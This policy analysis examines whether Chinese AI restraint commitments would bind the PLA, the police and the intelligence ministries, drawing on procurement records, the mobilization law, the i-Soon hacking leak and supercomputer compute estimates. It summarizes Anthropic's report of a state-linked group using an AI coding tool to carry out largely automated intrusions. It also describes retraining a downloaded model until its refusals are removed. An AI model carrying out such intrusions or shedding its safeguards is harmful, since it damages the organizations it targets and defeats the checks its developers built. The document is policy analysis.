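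The PLA's requests for bids are better evidence of that. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those it reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. One unit wanted to use "large foundation models" to work with video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. No small vendor could train such models from scratch on that kind of budget and schedule, so the winner would almost certainly have had to build on someone else's.

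### DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama

In 2025, PLA units began asking for particular companies' models by name. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that it had seen a dozen such tenders itself but couldn't verify all the documents Jamestown found.

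McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that could connect to "DeepSeek and other large models" and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which Washington bars from sale to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.
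- In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images.

Other units asked for DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". These requests don't show whether the units got what they asked for or whether it worked, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents aren't enough to support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

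The evidence on American models is less direct. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that PLA intelligence work very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. The May 2025 request may be an example, because it named a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's published model of that size was built on Meta's Llama.

The Anhui unit's phrase "and other large models" suggests that it would have accepted a substitute. The PLA seems to depend on a supply of good models it can download, not on any one company. If Beijing limited only DeepSeek, units could switch to Qwen within weeks. A limit would have to cover every Chinese company near the frontier, as well as foreign companies that publish their models.

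Cloud services seem to matter less than equipment on the buyer's own premises, which accounted for most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed. Several requests were for rented computing, including one in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) on a supercomputer cluster whose owner could also supply Nvidia chips. A rule making cloud firms report large jobs would therefore catch some PLA work, but probably a minority of it.

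### What Washington alleges

In June 2025 a US official accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and evading export controls (Reuters, *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, 2025). That October, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't respond when Reuters asked about military uses of their models, and Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips, Taipei Times reported. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a Chinese company has little to gain from discussing the PLA with a foreign reporter.

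The effect of limits on DeepSeek would depend on what kind of help it gave the PLA. If its engineers install and repair models for PLA units, an order to the company could withdraw that help. If the units simply download the files, DeepSeek has little or no control over them afterward. The published tenders fit the second possibility at least as well as the first, because other companies usually install the models.

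### Models the army already has

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so copies are already widespread and nobody can recall them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Chinese Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If Beijing banned all new models, the PLA would still have those already published.

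It can also run them without the suppliers' help. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a military language model from the Chinese company DataExa that can be combined with DeepSeek. The version with 130 billion parameters appears to need six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. That is plausible, since the parameters take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes each and the six chips hold 384. A headquarters could keep the whole system on site with no internet connection.

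A cap on training compute couldn't take away models the PLA already has, but it could keep the PLA from getting some future ones. Suppose a company has published a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and plans successors at 2 × 10²⁶ next year and 8 × 10²⁶ the year after. If Beijing imposes a cap of 10²⁶, the PLA keeps the first model but never gets the other two. The company could still release something better by improving its methods and using up to twice as many operations as the first model took, so progress would slow but not stop.

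Limits on large models would also somewhat slow improvement in the smaller models available to the PLA. The laboratory that wanted 16 Nvidia chips asked for models of 70 and 32 billion parameters, although DeepSeek had already published one with 671 billion. Developers often improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, which is called distillation, and DeepSeek did this with its own small models. If nobody trains a better large model, developers can't use its answers to improve the small ones.

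American companies could undo the effect of a Chinese cap on the PLA if they kept publishing larger models, because a PLA unit could download those even if the license prohibited it. A cap on both countries would mostly prevent this.

### Secret work for the army

A civilian company might also train a larger model for the army, under a secret contract, than a cap would otherwise allow. China has no training cap yet, so nobody knows what exemptions one would have, but the scholars' draft AI law excludes military development even when civilian companies do it. Under a cap with the same exclusion, a company with a PLA contract could train models that its competitors couldn't. This would be worse than a cap that had no effect on the army, because China's most capable model would be a military one and companies that wanted to stay at the frontier would have a reason to seek military contracts.

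The published contracts suggest that the PLA isn't yet a customer on that scale. The earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 174 days comes to about 84 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $167 million, nearly a third of the value of all the priced AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues found for a two-year period. The average contract with a private company in their study was worth $170,048.

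Classified budgets could certainly pay for a frontier training run. But the army would have to start buying something it currently gets for free, and more people would have to know about it. At present, a unit can benefit from a company's training run without revealing itself to the company.

The practical remedy is to apply the cap to the company's computers regardless of the customer. Beijing could do this without mentioning the PLA. A refusal would be conspicuous, though officials could cite commercial secrecy.

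### The mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law governs how the state turns civilian resources to military use in a war or emergency. The legislature passed the law in 2010 and received a draft of its first full revision in April 2026. It adopted the revision on 28 August, and the revision took effect on 1 October. The official text is in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), published by the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily* (人民日报).

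In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argued that the April draft made AI developers directly accountable to wartime planning and treated a civilian model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state could mobilize. The table matches six of the draft articles she discussed with their counterparts in the final law.

| Draft article | Final article | What the final text provides | When it applies |
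|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | The state makes mobilization more digital and "intelligentized", and strengthens the integrated national strategic system and capabilities | At all times |
| 7 | 7 | The state sets up a data service for mobilization and lawfully collects and uses closely related data | At all times |
| 44 | 46 | State Council and CMC departments assess the security of military supply chains and act on the results | At all times |
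| 45 | 47 | Organizations with military research, production or repair tasks stockpile what they need, including data and software, and hold drills | At all times |
| 46 | 48 | Governments and military bodies support dual-use technology and make civil and military standards more compatible | At all times |
| 47 | 49 | Organizations that supply technology, data, software and other inputs for those military tasks serve them first | Once the state declares mobilization |

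Hoffman discussed the stockpiling and priority-supply duties together, as rules for what happens to technology after a declaration of mobilization. The final text separates them. Stockpiling is a peacetime duty, but only for organizations that have been given military tasks. Priority supply also covers companies that just sell software to those organizations, but it begins only with mobilization. Moonshot might have no duty under either article today, depending on whether anyone has assigned it a military task. The government is unlikely to publish a list of these assignments.

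Other articles apply more easily to ordinary companies. Article 26 requires those surveyed for mobilization to supply accurate information, so officials could presumably ask an AI company how many chips it has. Under Article 63, local governments can take or requisition civilian resources if reserves fall short after a declaration of mobilization, and companies that refuse face fines, according to Deutsche Welle's *中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Deutsche Welle that the revision formally sets out how industries and technical staff must cooperate, and under what conditions.

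Hoffman's description of Kimi K3 as a mobilizable asset is convincing for wartime, but she also treats the conversion of civilian AI to military use as a present and permanent requirement. The planning duties are permanent, but none of the six articles obliges a company without military tasks to hand its model to the PLA in peacetime. The intelligence and data laws are a more likely basis for such a demand.

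The law also weakens the argument about indirect reach less than it first appears to. Officials can requisition an existing model, but not one that a cap stopped a company from training. They could requisition the chips and engineers to train it, but that would take months. By then China would probably be at war or close to it, and few people would expect an AI agreement to survive that. In the meantime, stockpiling does make old models harder to withdraw, because military suppliers have a legal duty to keep the software they need.

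The common standards in Article 48 could have a larger everyday effect. If civilian and military systems store data in the same formats, a PLA unit can replace one company's model with another's more cheaply. The PLA would then depend less on each supplier, but just as much on the industry as a whole.

### Which limits would reach the army

The argument is strongest for a cap or pause on new frontier training that covers all the large civilian laboratories. The PLA would keep the models it has, and the lack of new ones would affect it only gradually, as its rivals' models improved. A three-month pause would hardly affect a unit that is still installing last year's release. A three-year cap probably would have an effect, at least on coding, hacking and intelligence analysis, where better general models help directly. It would make little difference to missiles that use AI to recognize ships.

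The argument fails for limits on use. Suppose Beijing orders companies to ensure their models never choose human targets. The companies write the ban into their licenses and train the models to refuse. A PLA team downloads one, retrains it on its own examples until it stops refusing, and connects it to a drone. The company has obeyed the order and does not know what the PLA has done.

Safety testing before release would partly reach the military. If the tests led a company to remove dangerous knowledge about making pathogens, a PLA unit would download a model without it, though a determined team might put some of it back. Incident reporting, like limits on use, would mostly fail to reach the PLA, because a company can only report what it can see. It would know if a hacking agent escaped from its own servers, but not if one escaped from a copy in a PLA building.

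## What AI do the security ministries run, and who oversees it?

Like the PLA, China's police and intelligence services mostly use AI that civilian companies trained. On paper, government commitments would reach the MPS and the MSS more easily than the army, because they are State Council ministries. But they do much of their work through provincial offices and hired firms, and some of that work is secret hacking abroad.

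### What the police use

China's police run the world's largest surveillance network. For the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) analysed more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people who knew the contracts. She found local governments buying systems that track people, analyse their behavior and try to predict unrest in real time. The documents show what officials ordered but are much weaker evidence of how well the systems predict unrest.

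Beijing has pushed for this "predictive policing", using data to guess where trouble will happen or who will cause it. At a national meeting in January 2024, police chiefs decided that local forces would make more use of big data, according to The Star's *China's police pledge to build new quality combat capacity* (2024). The MPS wants forces to prevent risks including phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumors and "subversive activities", and a system used to find fraud gangs can also be used to look for protest organizers.

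Many of these tools don't need a frontier model. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the speech-recognition company iFlytek was helping the police develop a system to pick out particular voices in phone calls. In 2019 the group reverse-engineered an app that the police used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for things like using an unusual amount of electricity. A fairly simple program can raise such flags once the databases are linked.

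The police began using language models more recently. The Jamestown Foundation found them testing DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds on video, combine case files and advise officers on the street. In October 2025 it judged that most of these uses were still pilots and that officers mainly used the model to draft documents. But the book it cites for this came out in 2024, before DeepSeek spread through the police, so it is weak evidence of how they use the model.

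Lin (2025), of the MPS-run People's Public Security University of China, proposed DeepSeek as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service in *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work*. In the New York Times article *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, Wang (2025) described a Beijing conference where companies advertised AI to police officers, with robot dogs on display. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian research institute ASPI, drew on tests of language models, procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements. It concluded that the Party uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent early.

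The MPS also has its own research institutes, including the First Research Institute in Beijing and the Third in Shanghai. They work on police equipment and security technology, and neither is publicly known to have trained a frontier model.

### The police as regulator

The MPS was one of the seven agencies that issued the 2023 measures on generative AI. In 2025 it and the CAC jointly issued rules on face recognition, which the police use more than almost anyone else. According to the Sheehan study, the ministry was also among the nine bodies that signed general guidance on online algorithms in September 2021.

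This double role helps the police because, when agencies draft a rule together, the MPS can object to any clause that would burden its own forces. For example, the 2023 measures exclude in-house tools, including the models that detectives use in the office, though nothing in the text shows that the police asked for this.

The MPS's double role could also help a commitment to restrain AI take effect. If Beijing carried out the commitment through the same group of agencies, the MPS would have signed the rule and would know what it required, which can't be assumed of a PLA laboratory.

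Civilian regulators have started to advise state bodies on using AI. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning agency published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which concern language models in the government sector. A city police bureau is a department of the city government, so the guidelines plausibly cover a chatbot that helps officers write reports, but they probably have little bearing on a secret investigation.

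### What is known about state security

The MSS says a good deal about the dangers of AI but almost nothing about its own use of it. In April 2026 it warned about data poisoning, in which someone feeds a model false information to corrupt its answers, Trivium China reported. The starkest Chinese warnings about foreign AI models also came from the MSS, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. These warnings concern what others might do to China and place no limits on the ministry itself.

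Outside analysts have found much less on the MSS than on the army. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* uses patents, procurement records and military articles to document generative AI in PLA intelligence work, but only suggests that counterintelligence bodies might use it similarly. Recorded Future (2025) also identified a research institute, BIETA, with "almost certain" ties to the MSS. It inferred this from the backgrounds of people at the institute, and knew of no illicit activity there.

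Some evidence can't be attributed to a particular agency. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes China-linked actors who used generative AI to write propaganda for audiences in Hong Kong and Taiwan, collect information on US lawmakers and draft internal reports. "China-linked" could mean the MSS, the army, a propaganda office or a company trying to win favor with one of them.

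### The i-Soon files

The best evidence on how both ministries buy hacking services is a leak of more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor. Someone posted the files, which included contracts, product manuals and staff chats, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 16 February 2024.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* cites a count of 120 agreements by Natto, a group of analysts who study Asia. Of these, 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security bodies, 31 with other institutions and one with the PLA. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, found that the clients were all offices at the provincial level or lower, with none at the ministry level.

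In the files, AI is used to process more stolen email than people could read. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, describes a platform that used deep learning to classify emails and extract information from them. Working from screenshots and manuals, HarfangLab could only guess at what the AI did, which may have included working out who reported to whom in the victim's office. It dated this use to 2022 at the latest and expected later versions to use language models. Training for the original platform would have fallen far below any plausible cap.

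The leak has real limits as evidence:

- Nobody knows who posted the files or why. HarfangLab saw no sign of tampering, but couldn't rule out that the leaker had removed or altered something.
- Many files are sales material, so i-Soon may have exaggerated what it could do and whom it had hacked.
- Natto counted contracts of the Chengdu office, and one medium-sized company may not be typical of the whole industry.
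- The company's website listed the MPS itself as a customer, which doesn't fit Thompson's finding. The contracts are probably the better guide, since a website is where a company boasts.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers. It alleged that the company sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus, charging about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The defendants were at large at the time, and no court had tested the allegations.

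A Chinese government spokesperson told the French newspaper Le Monde that the government had "no links" to the activities described in the leak and that China prosecutes cyberattacks. But two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files got out, which suggests the files were genuine.

### Software testing and hacking

i-Soon also reported software flaws to the state. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part study by Germany's domestic intelligence service, explains the system. Since 2021, companies operating in China have had to report the flaws they find within 48 hours, and may not disclose them elsewhere. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which tests and certifies commercial software, runs one of the databases that hold such reports. BfV found that hackers working for the state can use the information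 in it. Western researchers generally regard the center as part of the MSS, although the center presents itself as a technical evaluator.

Suppose Beijing promised to test AI models before release and gave the job to this center. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its new model could find weaknesses in hospital software, it might fix the model before selling it, as the promise intended. But the MSS would also have learned which model to use and which weaknesses it had found. A foreign company would have good reason not to send its models there.

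### The campaign that Anthropic reported

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool. It investigated and assessed with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

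Anthropic could see what the accounts asked its model to do, so it was better placed to judge how automated the work was than to know who employed the people behind the accounts, and it named no ministry. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because an AI that sends thousands of requests will do most of the "work" by almost any count, even if the few human decisions mattered more.

Security researchers criticized Anthropic for publishing no technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could use to check its claims. Some doubted that the attackers could have got so much independent work out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defense.

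Anthropic itself gave grounds for some of the doubts. It first reported that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands in total, often several per second. It also disclosed that the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

Beijing has repeatedly denied involvement in offensive hacking, according to an Associated Press report carried by Central Maine after the i-Soon leak. That general denial doesn't answer Anthropic's specific claims, but Anthropic hasn't given outsiders enough evidence to settle them either. Its claim about automation seems well supported, but its attribution rests largely on trust in the company.

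If Anthropic is right, the group did all this without a Chinese model, so a Chinese cap on training would have made no difference. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but a group that lost its accounts could switch to a downloaded model, as a PLA unit could.

### Who can give the orders

The State Council formally directs both ministries, but the Party has more say in practice. Party regulations from 2019 require the police and state security to accept the Party's "absolute leadership" and to report major matters upward. The Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission supervises them for the Party. Chen Wenqing, a former minister of state security, became its head in 2022. Grey Dynamics' *China's Intelligence Community* describes the intelligence agencies as separate organizations working in parallel under centralized Party control.

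Xi also chairs the Party's National Security Commission, which he set up after taking power. In May 2023 it called for better governance of AI security. The commission publishes little beyond short summaries of its meetings, so it could forbid both ministries from using AI agents against certain targets without any public record of the decision.

A State Council regulation that the Party commissions opposed would probably fail. An instruction from Xi through either commission would matter more to an MSS officer than anything the CAC published. The Party's discipline inspectors could punish officers who ignored it, but they work for the same leadership and don't report to the public.

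### Which promises would touch them

The ministries mostly use models, so the kinds of restraint that get the most attention would affect them least.

| Commitment | Effect on the police | Effect on the MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or pause on large training runs | Face and voice recognition carry on, and language tools improve more slowly | Much the same, and hackers can still use foreign models |
| Human control of military operations | None | None, unless "military" includes cyberattacks |
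| Ban on AI attacks against certain targets, such as hospitals | Covers hackers whom the police hire | Direct |
| Incident reporting | Applies if a police tool does harm abroad | Direct, but the ministry would have to admit to an operation |
| Testing before release | The ministry could help write the rules | A center linked to the ministry might do the testing |

A general rule requiring human control would also place few limits on the hackers. In the campaign Anthropic described, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so an official could call it human-controlled.

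None of China's promises so far seems aimed at domestic surveillance, which Beijing would almost certainly call an internal affair. Cyberattacks are a more promising subject for a commitment, because the United States has raised them and China wants protection from them too. Xi's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking shows that Beijing will at least discuss the subject.

In 2020 the United States restricted exports to the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science over abuses in Xinjiang. It lifted the restriction in November 2023, when Xi and Biden agreed to resume cooperation against drugs, which the ministry then helped lead. So the ministry can carry out an agreement with the United States, at least when it concerns drug traffickers and not the ministry's own methods. There is no comparable public example for the MSS.

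### Provincial bureaus and hired firms

The MSS collects most of its foreign intelligence through provincial departments and city bureaus, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Shanghai's bureau, for example, works on the United States and its main allies, and Zhejiang's department has worked on northern Europe. Local police forces also do most of the MPS's work, and local governments pay for much of their equipment.

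Some departments set up front companies. Hainan's created one with help from a local university, and US prosecutors allege that Hubei's set up another in about 2010. An order to the department should reach such a company quickly. i-Soon, by contrast, was a private business that looked for clients, and it sometimes hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. BfV describes a chat in which staff discussed data, supposedly about NATO's secretary general, that they had offered to clients who didn't want it.

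Suppose Beijing promises that its agencies won't use AI agents against foreign hospitals, and every provincial MSS department obeys the minister's order to comply. A private firm with no current MSS contract could still use an agent to hack a hospital chain and offer the patient records to a city police bureau, which never received the order because the MSS doesn't command the police. This is plausible, since HarfangLab found an Indian hospital chain among i-Soon's targets, though it couldn't always tell which targets the company had broken into.

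Holding China responsible would also be harder. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A firm's hacking on its own initiative might not meet that test, and lawyers could argue about whether China would become responsible by buying the data afterwards.

Beijing has ways to control these firms. It could forbid bureaus to buy data obtained in prohibited ways, and prosecute firms that sell it. BfV lists certificates that i-Soon needed for classified work, and the authorities could withdraw them. Chats translated by HarfangLab suggest that the MPS gives selected provinces the software flaws found at a national hacking contest. If so, it could withhold them from an office that broke the rules. i-Soon advertised almost all of its platforms as keeping detailed logs of what each user did,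 which an inspector could read.

It is unclear whether anyone would use these powers. According to the Jamestown Foundation, i-Soon's executives worked with a competitor to fix bids, at their government clients' expense, and BfV described a market in which companies could apparently act without control. After the leak, the Chinese government extended its secrecy rules to cover data about government contracts. That may prevent another leak, but it also means fewer people in China could lawfully reveal that a bureau had bought something it shouldn't have.

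## Could military-run supercomputers escape limits on computing power?

A training cap enforced through cloud firms would miss any institute with a big enough computer of its own. PLA researchers have built several of China's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use to simulate weather, molecules and nuclear explosions. If one of these could train a frontier model, the PLA could avoid a cap that applied only to companies.

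### The Tianhe and Sunway machines

NUDT, the military university under the CMC, builds the Tianhe supercomputers, including the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines at the national supercomputing centres in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou. The centres aren't PLA units. Sun Yat-sen University hosts the one in Guangzhou, Hunan University runs the one in Changsha, and a district government set up the Tianjin centre with NUDT.

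The Sunway line's military origins are less visible. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* credits a national research center for parallel computing with both TaihuLight, in Wuxi, and the older BlueLight, in Jinan. But Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* says the Jiangnan institute, also in Wuxi, develops the Sunway processors. The PLA's 56th Research Institute owns Jiangnan, according to a US export-control notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The notice placed the 56th under the General Staff, which Xi had abolished three years earlier. Wikipedia's *Jiangnan Computing Lab* treats the two institutes as one and places it in the Cyberspace Force. That would fit the 2024 reorganization, though Wikipedia is weak evidence about a military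 unit.

Civilian institutions paid for TaihuLight and run it. The science ministry, the province and the city shared the cost, according to South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations*. Tsinghua University has operated the machine since the end of 2015, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016). The Wuxi centre, which houses TaihuLight, has customers in fields including medicine, oil exploration and financial analysis. The Shenzhen centre served more than 30,000 clients in its first decade, and the Zhengzhou centre sells computing to companies and universities.

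Shenzhen now has the fastest machine on the public ranking, LineShine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) names the builder as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the US government lists as another name for the Shenzhen centre. Nobody has officially said who designed LineShine's processor. LineShine's chief designer directs both the Shenzhen centre, which has no NUDT machine, and the Guangzhou centre, which has one, according to the author biographies in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and Huang, 2026). Sharing a director with Guangzhou is not evidence that the PLA controls LineShine.

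### Why the United States blacklisted them

Exporters need a license to send American goods to anyone on the US Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and boards in the Tianhe machines, which the US government believed were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". A 2019 notice added Jiangnan and Sugon, a computer maker that had publicly acknowledged having military customers.

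The Sunway centres followed in April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added the centres in Wuxi, Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, along with three chip designers. It gave the same reason for all seven, that they supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. A reader can't tell from that wording whether the Zhengzhou centre, for instance, had helped design missiles or had only rented time to a military university.

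None of the three notices includes evidence that outsiders could check. Still, NUDT's military status isn't in dispute, and a country that no longer tests nuclear weapons has an obvious use for computers that simulate them. The public case against the commercial centres is weaker.

### Why the fastest machines left the ranking

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their scores on a benchmark, which operators run and report themselves. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021. A Chinese scientist involved in the work told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). The common explanation is that publishing speeds would invite more sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a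 CPU-only behemoth* reports that Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, a founder of the list, that they weren't allowed to submit.

China kept at least two very fast machines, the Sunway OceanLight and NUDT's Tianhe-3, off the TOP500 list. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* gives outside estimates of about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ sustained operations a second, respectively. Both were also missing from a Chinese computing society's own top 100, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025).

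In June 2026 China submitted the LineShine supercomputer for public listing, but the Tianhe and Sunway machines stayed unlisted. LineShine was the safest to disclose because it has no Western parts for Washington to cut off and reportedly took no public money. A commitment that relied on this kind of voluntary reporting would probably miss the machines with military builders.

### Would Chinese rules on computing power include the centres?

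Beijing has mostly used its measures on computing power to expand and share it. In 2023 the science ministry began linking supercomputing centres into a "supercomputing internet", whose online marketplace opened in April 2024. In October 2023 the industry ministry, the CAC and four other agencies set national targets for computing capacity, including supercomputers. Measures like these naturally cover the national centres, but they don't limit the size of a training run, and no published Chinese rule appears to require a centre to report one.

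If Beijing adopted a cap, it could impose it on the national centres through civilian channels, since ministries, local governments and universities fund and run them. A PLA team that rented time at Wuxi would then be subject to the cap, unless the rule exempted military jobs. But a State Council rule on computing centres would not cover the machines inside NUDT or the Jiangnan institute, because those bodies take orders from the CMC.

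### Two kinds of speed

The TOP500 figures overstate how useful these machines are for AI because they measure 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Simulations of the weather or of an explosion need that precision because each step builds on the last and small rounding errors grow. Training a neural network involves many small, rough adjustments, so 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits are usually good enough.

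Any chip can do more 16-bit operations than 64-bit ones in the same time, but the ratio varies a lot between chips. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the newest Sunway machine has 102,400 nodes, each with a peak of 13.8 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 55.3 trillion at 16 bits. The whole machine therefore peaks at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at the 64-bit precision used in science and 5.7 × 10¹⁸ at the 16-bit precision used in AI. That is a ratio of four, compared with about 15 for Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI.

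The same gap appears on a mixed-precision benchmark. LineShine reached 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 3.6 times its TOP500 score, while El Capitan, an American machine with a lower TOP500 score, reached 16.7 × 10¹⁸. Real training is slower still. A team training a model on LineShine to compress satellite images sustained 1.54 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about a seventh of the machine's theoretical 16-bit speed.

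### The BaGuaLu experiment

The best-known attempt to train a very large language model on a Chinese supercomputer is BaGuaLu, which researchers from Tsinghua and other institutions published in 2022. Their software spread a model over more than 37 million processor cores, nearly all of the newest Sunway machine. They trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, more than Google's largest at the time, and showed that the software could handle 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion, according to The Decoder's *China researches brain-scale AI*.

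These numbers measure the size of the models, not how much they were trained, so they are not evidence of frontier AI. BaGuaLu builds models as a "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network, so the parameter count can grow very large while the arithmetic stays manageable. The demonstrations at 14.5 and 174 trillion parameters showed that such a model would fit and run on the machine. Training one until it performed well at any task would take vastly more operations.

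The more useful result is the speed, just over 10¹⁸ operations a second in mixed precision. That is less than a fifth of the machine's 16-bit peak and close to the speed the satellite-image team got from LineShine four years later.

BaGuaLu is also a reason not to define limits by parameter count. The Commerce Ministry's proposed export threshold of 2 trillion parameters is just above the size of the model the team trained. A supercomputer could easily train a nearly useless model that exceeds the threshold, while a smaller, much better-trained model could fall below it.

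### Sixteen years for one model

One estimate puts the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A machine sustaining 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 16 years to complete that training. In 90 days it would complete about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 percent of the total. Newer models have probably used more.

The table repeats the calculation for other computers. The 100,000 modern chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier examples. The last row covers the PLA laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025, with each chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak.

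| Computer | Operations a second | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway, at BaGuaLu's speed | 10¹⁸ | 116 days | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| LineShine, at the satellite-image team's speed | 1.54 × 10¹⁸ | 75 days | 2.1 years | 10 years |
| LineShine, at its mixed-precision benchmark speed | 7.92 × 10¹⁸ | 15 days | 146 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 modern AI chips | 10²⁰ | 28 hours | 12 days | 58 days |
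| 16 H100 chips | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 50 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |

The third row is an upper limit, because no one has trained a language model at close to that speed on LineShine. For AI, a supercomputer running at 10¹⁸ operations per second equals about 1,000 modern chips, or 2,500 H100s. In November 2026 the research company Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in the 96 large AI data centers it tracks, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. The average center has about 66 times the supercomputer's AI computing power.

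On these figures, a military supercomputer could train a model past 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in about four months. It could not realistically reach 10²⁶, because the army would have to give one model the whole machine for three years, leaving no capacity for warhead and weather simulations. Three such machines together would still need just over a year, and they are in different cities, which makes it much harder to train one model across them.

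A threshold set at the frontier would therefore still allow large training runs on the supercomputers. DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the base of the model that PLA units request by name. At H100 speeds, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A machine running at 10¹⁸ operations per second could do that in about 47 days, if engineers could get their software to run well on its unusual processors. The PLA could train its own model of that class under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, though it has little reason to while it can download one.

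### What the PLA is known to have bought

The PLA chip purchases on public record are very small. McFaul and Bresnick found a laboratory that wanted 16 H100s, which is one of the larger requests for named Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in January 2024 that an unnamed PLA unit in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and then for a single H100. A request for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster was also modest. If every core ran at the 16-bit peak that Lockwood, an independent supercomputing specialist, has documented for a LineShine core, the job would total about 3 × 10²² operations.

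The PLA would need about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly 2,000 times as many as that laboratory wanted. Nobody has published evidence of a military purchase on that scale.

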